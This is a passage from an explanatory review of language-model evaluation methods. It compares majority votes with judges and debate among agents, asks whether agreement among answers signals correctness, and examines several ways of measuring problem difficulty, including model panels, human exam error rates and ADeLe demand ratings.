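Yang and colleagues' results on two sets of factual questions support the objection in one case and counter it in another. On 3,000 questions from TriviaQA, when the vote was wrong but some agent was right, a plain judge chose the right answer 53.0% of the time and the trained AgentAuditor did so 47.7% of the time. But the overall scores imply that the judge corrected about 152 of the vote's wrong answers and replaced about 192 right answers with wrong ones, while AgentAuditor corrected about 136 and replaced about 31. Compared with the vote, the judge lowered accuracy by 1.3 points and AgentAuditor raised it by 3.5.

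On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the trained AgentAuditor rescued about 186 answers and broke about 80, for a gain of 4.4 points. Rescuing minority answers can therefore be worthwhile, but a high rescue rate isn't evidence of a net gain unless the break rate and the group sizes are also known.

When the vote was wrong, all three agents were wrong in 83.1% of cases on MuSiQue and 76.2% on TriviaQA, so choosing a different agent's answer would not have fixed most of the errors. On these benchmarks, better agents would help more than a better way of choosing among their answers.

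### What happens to a right minority in a discussion

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested debate on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has players who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either, and the agents must work out every player's role from the players' statements. Each agent first assigned all the roles on its own, then the agents discussed one player at a time.

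Before each round of discussion, Wu and colleagues recorded whether an agent was right about the player's role and whether it was in the majority. Agents that started in a correct majority were right after the round more than 97% of the time. Agents that started in a wrong majority corrected themselves far less often, from 3.6% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in one team to 34.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures cover an agent's answer about one role, so they don't measure how often a whole puzzle goes from wrong to right.

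After debate, the teams' accuracy on whole puzzles rose from 17.3% to 69.3% with four players and from 3.3% to 36.0% with eight. These gains are possible even if wrong majorities are hard to overturn, because the agents often had no majority view of a role at first, and correcting a few roles can make a whole puzzle correct.

Some of the improvement may not come from debate. A supervisor model, such as GPT-5, settled any role on which the final vote had no winner. The supervisor's decisions can't explain why the agents' own accuracy on four-player puzzles rose from 35.3% to 77.1%, but going through the players one at a time might have helped even an agent working alone. A control in which agents reconsider each role without seeing the others' arguments would separate this effect from that of debate.

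Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, measured what happens to right answers on 2,450 difficult medical questions. They ran each method three times, and all the agents were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens used, compared with one answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 39.88% | 1.0 times |
| Vote of five | 41.06% | 5.0 times |
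| Committee: five agents review one another's answers, then a judge decides | 42.20% | 10.7 times |
| Evidence board: a judge sees the five agents' pooled evidence without their names or vote counts | 41.89% | 6.1 times |

The committee scored 1.1 points higher than the vote, using about twice the computation. The evidence board's gain of 0.8 points could be due to chance. For all three multi-agent methods, at least one first answer was right on a further 13% to 14% of the questions.

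Ji and colleagues then looked at questions on which the most common first answer was wrong but a less common one was right. The committee still chose the popular wrong answer on 73.25% of them, and the evidence board on 59.61%. Hiding the vote counts and the agents' names may have helped, but the two methods also differ in that only the committee's agents revised their answers.

In a separate test with four communication patterns, more than 90% of discussions stopped after one round under the normal stopping rules. Forcing them to continue for six rounds used 33 to 49 times as many tokens as a single answer and brought no consistent improvement.

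### When a judge does better than a vote

Ji and colleagues also compared judges and votes on stored answers, so that only the final choice differed. They used 16,278 questions from five benchmarks and repeatedly drew eight answers to each. A vote was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's top-ranked answer was right 69.0% of the time. Accuracy was highest, at about 71%, when the vote gave more weight to answers that the judge ranked higher.

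The judge's advantage depended on how common correct answers were. Ji and colleagues grouped the questions by the share of correct answers in a larger set from the same model, so the groups depended less on the eight answers being tested.

| Share of right answers in the bank | Judge's accuracy minus the vote's |
|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 1/8 | +6.0 points |
| 1/8 to 5/8 | +7.9 points |
| Above 5/8 and below 1 | −3.2 points |

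Sorting questions by the sampled answers themselves gives a much larger contrast, partly because of how the questions are grouped. With six answers per question, the judge led the vote by 40.1 points when fewer than a quarter of the answers were right, meaning exactly one of the six. A vote can hardly ever pick the right answer in that case, so the 40.1 points are close to the judge's own success rate. When at least a quarter of the answers were right, the vote led by 4.0 points.

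With 16 answers per question, the judge beat the vote by 20.8 points in the first group and trailed it by 8.2 points in the second. These differences cancel out if the second group is about two and a half times as large as the first. Over all the questions, the judge trailed by 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. A judge therefore seems most useful when there are only a few answers to choose from.

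### Fifteen models on Colombian law

When agents differ in ability, a vote can do worse than the best of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option legal questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 276 correctly (90.5%), and the weakest scored 57.7%. A vote of all 15 got 257 right (84.3%).

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, or 300 of the 305. If 15 models each guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions, since 1 − 0.75¹⁵ is 0.987, so the 98.4% does not show that the models together know almost all of the law in the test. A method that picks among the models' answers could score at most 98.4%, and only by recognising the right answer whenever a model gave it.

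The vote was wrong on 43 questions that at least one model answered correctly. Some of those right answers must have come from knowledge, because the best model alone solved 19 more questions than the vote. If a user already knows which model is best, using that model is simpler and more accurate than taking an equally weighted vote. The user should identify the best model on separate questions, so that the choice doesn't depend on a lucky score.

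### What a deployed system can see

An evaluator needs the answer key to sort problems into these groups. A deployed system has no key, so it can detect that its agents split four to one but not whether the four are right. It therefore can't apply a rule such as "vote when the majority is right and use a judge when the minority is right".

The size of the split does carry some information. In the example with five independent agents, these are the chances that the larger side is right:

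| Split | Larger side is right |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 64% |
| 4 to 1 | 45% |
| 3 to 2 | 37% |

Answers with more agreement are more likely to be right, but even unanimous answers are wrong more than a third of the time. On this benchmark, always siding with the minority when the vote is split would raise accuracy by 8 points. In the debates that He and colleagues studied, the minority was right in only a quarter of the splits, so the same rule would have greatly lowered accuracy. A system can't tell from the splits alone whether siding with the minority would help or hurt.

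Real agents can also often agree on wrong answers. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the three agents were unanimous on 40.1% of the MuSiQue questions, but only 37.6% of those unanimous answers were right. On TriviaQA, 77.1% of the unanimous answers were right. Unanimity can therefore be a much weaker sign of a right answer on one set of questions than on another.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is a study of whether agreement among one model's repeated answers indicates that the answer is correct. Fifty-three students in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1 to questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME, with 50 answers per question in each condition. The rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, so agreement was only a weak to moderate guide to correctness.

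The largest model's answers agreed with each other most often, but that agreement was the least reliable sign of a correct answer. In 77% of the GPQA question results that the students submitted for GPT-4.1, at least 80% of the model's answers were the same. The most common answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement cases, compared with 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it was told to reason step by step.

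These models date from 2025, and current ones will have different error rates. The reason for the failure still applies, though. A model that repeats the same mistake every time looks as certain as one that answers correctly every time. Using different models solves only part of this problem, because their errors are also correlated.

A developer who wants to use agreement as a confidence signal should therefore test it on problems with known answers, similar to those the system will face. For each size of split, the developer can record how often the larger side is right, how often a judge chooses a correct minority answer, and how often it overturns a correct majority. The system can then call the judge only for splits where it corrected more answers than it made wrong. The developer should check this rule on a second set of problems, because a rule tuned to a few hundred splits can easily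 fit chance patterns in them.

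## Checking panel-based difficulty against other measures

A low correct-answer count means only that few models in the panel solved a problem. To check whether the problem is hard in any other sense, an evaluator has to compare the count with a measure that doesn't come from those models' answers. The main measures define difficulty differently and suit different purposes.

| Measure | A problem is hard if | Most useful for |
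|---|---|---|
| Panel count | few of the chosen models solve it | comparing models similar to the panel |
| Human error rate | few of the people tested solve it | checking whether models fail where people do |
| Author's label | its author expects it to be hard | planning a benchmark before any tests |
| Number of steps | its solution is long | studying one kind of problem, such as school arithmetic |
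| Demand ratings | it needs a high level of some named ability | explaining failures and predicting results on new problems |

### Thousands of models against the usual labels

The largest comparison uses results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection run by Hugging Face. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted a Rasch model to each of six benchmarks, using 4,354 to 5,870 language models per benchmark. They compared the fitted difficulties with school grades, experts' ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and the lengths of questions and answers.

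Most of the correlations with difficulty were close to zero. The two highest were 0.56, for answer length in the MATH competition problems, and 0.49, for the number of steps in GSM8K. But each measure had a negative correlation in another benchmark, −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro and −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that what is hard for language models differs from what people consider hard. Their evidence only partly supports this, because most of their measures aren't based on how people perform. Answer length is a property of the text, and grade level reflects when pupils are taught a topic, not how many of them get the question wrong.

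Zhang and colleagues reported much better agreement with people for EIP, the method first called RankLLM. EIP agreed with the majority on 90.0% of the question pairs they tested, compared with 62.9% for the plain count. If the pairs were a random sample, the plain count's rank correlation (Kendall's tau) would be about 0.26, which is its 62.9% agreement minus its 37.1% disagreement. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent about simple panel measures, and the 90.0% applies only to EIP's weighting of competent models' failures. That figure also measures agreement with people's opinions about which question is harder, and nobody checked how often people would get those questions wrong.

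An evaluator can also choose a panel whose difficulty rankings match people's. According to Kordi and colleagues, Easy2Hard-Bench (2024) made its difficulty labels this way, by searching for a subset of models whose rankings best fitted human annotators' judgements. Such labels are an inexpensive substitute for human ratings, but because the panel was chosen to agree with those ratings, the agreement is no evidence that models and people struggle with the same questions. A search through thousands of models will find some that match partly by luck, so a fair check needs human judgements that the search didn't use.

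### Error rates from a national exam

Exam results are a more direct measure of human difficulty. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) contains 664 mathematics problems from the Korean university entrance exam between 2014 and 2025, and includes the share of examinees who answered wrongly for 339 of them. These rates come from the study website of Korea's educational broadcaster, which gathers answers from a large share of examinees after each exam. The exam authority doesn't publish figures for individual problems.

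The table gives the average accuracy of the models that Park and colleagues tested, first with little or no reasoning and then with more.

| Examinees who answered wrongly | Problems | Little reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 148 | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| 51–75% | 113 | 32.5% | 69.7% |
| 76% or more | 78 | 25.3% | 58.6% |

On average, models do worse on problems that more people get wrong, but the relationship is much weaker for individual problems. Human error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across problems when the models used little reasoning, and 18% when they used more (correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42 in magnitude). The points that examiners assigned to each problem explained only 15% and 5%, but every problem in this set is worth either 3 or 4 points, so the points can distinguish only two levels of difficulty.

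Differences in format probably weaken the match. Examinees saw 203 of the 339 problems with five answer options, whereas the models had to answer without options. If 10% of examinees can solve such a problem and the rest guess at random, 28% will get it right, which puts it in the middle group. Only 9 of the 203 multiple-choice problems are in the hardest group, compared with 69 of the other 136. Guessing could explain part of the difference, and the exam may also reserve its hardest problems for the short-answer format.

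Models' own answers predicted their accuracy better. With little reasoning, disagreement between models on a problem explained 79% of the variation in accuracy, but Park and colleagues point out that this is circular. Disagreement is greatest when half the models solve a problem and smallest when all or none do, so it depends directly on the accuracy it is supposed to predict. When they measured disagreement in the other reasoning setting, it still explained 47–60%. A panel is therefore better for predicting which problems similar models will fail.

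Checking whether a model fails on the same problems as people requires human error rates. For each model, Park and colleagues measured the share of problems on which it did worse than the examinees, before and after it got more time to reason. They then subtracted the drop in that share on easy problems from the drop on hard ones. A model whose share falls by 60 percentage points on hard problems and 40 on easy ones scores +20.

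GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 had similar accuracies at full reasoning effort, 93.2% and 94.1%, but scored +18.0 and −4.0 on this measure. Park and colleagues treat such contrasts as a sign that models with equal accuracy can fail on very different problems. However, the measure compares improvements, so two models that make identical mistakes after reasoning could still get different scores because their starting performance differed. Listing the problems that each model fails after reasoning would show whether their failures actually differ.

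### Labels based on the number of steps

Pall's difficulty labels for the Indian financial regulation questions don't predict difficulty for models. Pall labelled 160 questions easy because they required finding one fact, 182 medium because they combined several clauses or needed a calculation, and 64 hard because they spanned several legal documents or needed complex arithmetic. Only three models' accuracy fell steadily from easy to medium to hard, and those models come first in this table.

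| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.5% | 89.0% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 79.4% | 76.4% | 73.4% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 79.4% | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| **Average of all twelve models** | 80.1% | 80.2% | 80.1% |

With 64 hard questions, a single model's accuracy can easily be off by five points, so some of the irregular patterns are noise. But noise doesn't explain why seven of the twelve models did better on hard questions than on easy ones, or why the averages are nearly equal. Pall suggests that the hard questions often state the whole chain of legal amendments in the text, while a medium question can depend on one qualifying phrase.

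The scoring compared the wording of each answer with a reference, which may also have hidden real differences. Pall attributes Gemini 2.5 Pro's steep decline to this scoring method. When another language model judged the answers by their content, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 94.8%.

The type of question predicted difficulty better than the label did. The twelve models averaged 84.0% on questions about what a rule says and 67.2% on calculations. The number of steps seems to predict difficulty best when all the problems are of one type, as in GSM8K, where a longer solution usually means more arithmetic of the same kind.

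### Training on one difficulty group

Difficulty groups summarize models' past answers, but they could also predict how models learn. Kordi and colleagues tested this by dividing each benchmark into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest, then training a model on one group and testing it on the other nine. They used seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Models improved most on the groups next to the one they were trained on, and improved less as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, the trained model was sometimes worse than the original. On BIG-Bench Hard, for instance, training on the hardest problems lowered accuracy on easy ones. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any one group made almost no difference to accuracy on the others. On GSM8K, training helped Qwen models across several groups but did little for Llama models.

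These results suggest that problems with similar panel difficulty have something in common, though it may not be difficulty. BIG-Bench Hard contains many different tasks, and neighbouring groups may share more of them. Faulty problems could explain some of the losses, because wrong answer keys collect in the hardest group and training on them teaches wrong answers. The groups were also small, from about 76 problems in one benchmark to 1,203 in MMLU-Pro. Repeating the experiment within single tasks, after checking the answer keys, would help separate these explanations.

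Kordi and colleagues conclude that evaluators can't assume a model with a good score on a very hard benchmark will also score well on easier problems. Their results support testing both, at least for models trained mainly on hard problems.

### When one scale is not enough

Every measure so far ranks problems in a single order, but models can have different strengths. In the BIG-Bench Hard data that Luo and colleagues analysed, a small Phi-3 model solved 3,253 of 5,761 problems and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 3,239. Their totals differ by only 14, but on 2,158 problems (37%) one model was right and the other was wrong.

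That figure alone doesn't rule out a single difficulty scale. Two models with these accuracies would differ on about 49% of the problems if their results were unrelated, so some of the disagreement could be due to chance. Evidence that the models have separate strengths has to come from patterns in the problems each one solves.

Luo and colleagues looked for such patterns with a latent space item response model. It extends the Rasch model by placing every language model and every problem on a two-dimensional map and subtracting the distance between them:

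log-odds of success = ability − difficulty − distance

A language model whose ability is one unit above a problem's difficulty has a 73% chance of solving it if the two are at the same point on the map, but a 27% chance if the distance between them is 2. A language model therefore does better on problems close to it than its overall ability and their difficulty would suggest. The fitting procedure calculates the positions using only the table of right and wrong answers from 1,348 language models.

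Much of the resulting map grouped problems by their correct answer. In a task about following directions, the 145 problems with the answer "No" formed one cluster and the 105 with the answer "Yes" formed another. In a logic task called Web of Lies, BgGPT solved all 122 problems whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No", while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse. Each model apparently gave a single answer to every problem, and so got about half of the task right. A third model, calme, solved more than 90% of each set.

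Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from the mix of correct answers. Removing this effect moved the Phi model from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model from 344th to 97th. It is too early to call the adjusted ranking fairer. In a separate test with 17 models, a similar adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with one obtained by scoring the full text of the options from 0.98 to 0.88.

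The map reflected more than answer preferences. In a smaller panel of 100 models, adding the map improved predictions of held-out results in all ten tests, even after Luo and colleagues accounted for the task and the correct answer. Evaluators can start by comparing solve rates between problems with different correct answers within the same task. If most "No" problems look hard and most "Yes" problems look easy, the models may simply be biased toward answering "Yes".

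### Rating what a problem demands

ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", describes problems by the abilities they require instead of by how many models solve them. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) wrote its 18 rating scales in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and features such as how unusual or long a task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more.

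GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, with an average agreement of 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect. These ratings depend on the text of the problem, so changing the models in a panel doesn't affect them.

Zhou and colleagues, for example, measure a model's logical reasoning by tracking how its success rate falls as problems demand more of it. At each level of demand, they use only problems whose other demands are no higher than that level, so that a lack of knowledge is less likely to look like poor reasoning. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time.

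One example is a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. It scores 90.5% on GSM8K, where problems typically demand levels 0 to 2 on the same scales, and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad mathematics benchmark, where they typically demand about 4 or 5. Its scores on the easier part of OlymMATH (61.8%) and on the science questions of GPQA (59.1%) are nearly equal, but for different reasons, since GPQA demands less reasoning and more scientific knowledge. Grouping problems by how many models in a panel solve them could put problems from both in the same medium group.

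The ratings can also show when a problem is hard only because it is long. A preprint of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), describes an exercise that counts as correct only if all ten of its simple additions are right. A model that gets each addition right 95% of the time would pass 60% of such exercises. The panel count would be lower than for a single addition, but ADeLe would rate the exercise higher on volume and the same on quantitative reasoning.

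Unlike a count, a demand rating is available before any model has tried the problem. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the demand ratings and that model's past results. They calculated how often the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a problem the model solved than to one it failed. Guessing would do this 50% of the time. The predictors averaged 84% on familiar tasks, 81% on new tasks and 75% on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 79% on new ones.

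ADeLe doesn't need a panel, but it relies on a language model, GPT-4o, to rate the problems. GPT-4o may misjudge the demands of problems it can't solve, and people checked only a sample of its ratings. The current collection also has very few problems at level 5 or above, which are the most relevant to the strongest models. An evaluator can use counts to find the problems that models fail, then use demand ratings to identify likely reasons.

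### How difficulty labels age

Because panels go out of date, an evaluator has to decide whether to keep the old difficulty groups or sort the problems again. Suppose a 2024 panel puts 100 problems in the hard group. A typical 2024 model solves 20 of them, and a typical 2026 model solves 80. If the evaluator keeps the old groups, the hard-group score rises by 60 percentage points. If the evaluator sorts the problems again using 2026 models, most of those 80 move to easier groups, and the 2026 model might score 20% on the new hard group, so comparing only the two hard-group scores would show no progress.

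Frozen labels are the right choice for measuring progress because they keep the problems in each group the same. The order of the groups can also hold for newer models outside the panel. When Kordi and colleagues tested newer Qwen3 models that were not used to estimate difficulty, accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. They warn, however, that the difficulty of each problem may also change as models' abilities change.

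Frozen groups eventually stop distinguishing the best models, as do human difficulty labels. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on the Korean exam problems, missing only about two of the 339. The hardest group still contains the problems that at least 76% of examinees failed, but it can no longer separate models that score this high.

Re-estimating difficulty with current models restores those distinctions if the benchmark still has enough problems that some current models fail. But every new estimate changes what "hard" means. Fitted difficulties have no fixed zero point, so to keep the scale comparable, the evaluator needs to either fit old and new models together or hold the difficulties of some problems at their old values. The second option hides progress if those problems have become easier, for example because models saw them in training.

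One check for such exposure is to compare a model's accuracy on problems published before and after its training data ends. Park and colleagues did this for GPT-5, whose data ends around September 2024, and found no drop in accuracy on the exam held that November.

Old models may not remain available. By the time Pall repeated the financial tests, one hosting service had withdrawn four of the twelve models, and Google no longer offered Gemini 2.5 Pro to new users. Pall reran the other eleven, using different hosts for some. Ten scores changed by at most 4.2 points, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill gained 10.6. Limits on answer length had also changed, so the cause is unclear. Evaluators should save the original answers, because a rerun under the same model name may not reproduce them.

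Keeping both sets of labels takes little extra work once the new panel has run. This table of invented data sorts 300 problems by their groups in 2024 and 2026, using the same thresholds for both years.

| | Easy in 2026 | Medium in 2026 | Hard in 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy in 2024** | 146 | 3 | 1 | 150 |
| **Medium in 2024** | 70 | 15 | 5 | 90 |
| **Hard in 2024** | 24 | 18 | 18 | 60 |
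| **Total** | 240 | 36 | 24 | 300 |

The evaluator can report progress on the 60 problems that were hard in 2024 and compare current models on the 60 that are now medium or hard. The 18 problems that were hard in both years need checking first, because they are the most likely to have wrong answer keys or missing information. The problem that went from easy to hard also needs checking. Better models rarely lose the ability to solve an easy problem, so a change in the prompt or scoring is a more likely cause.
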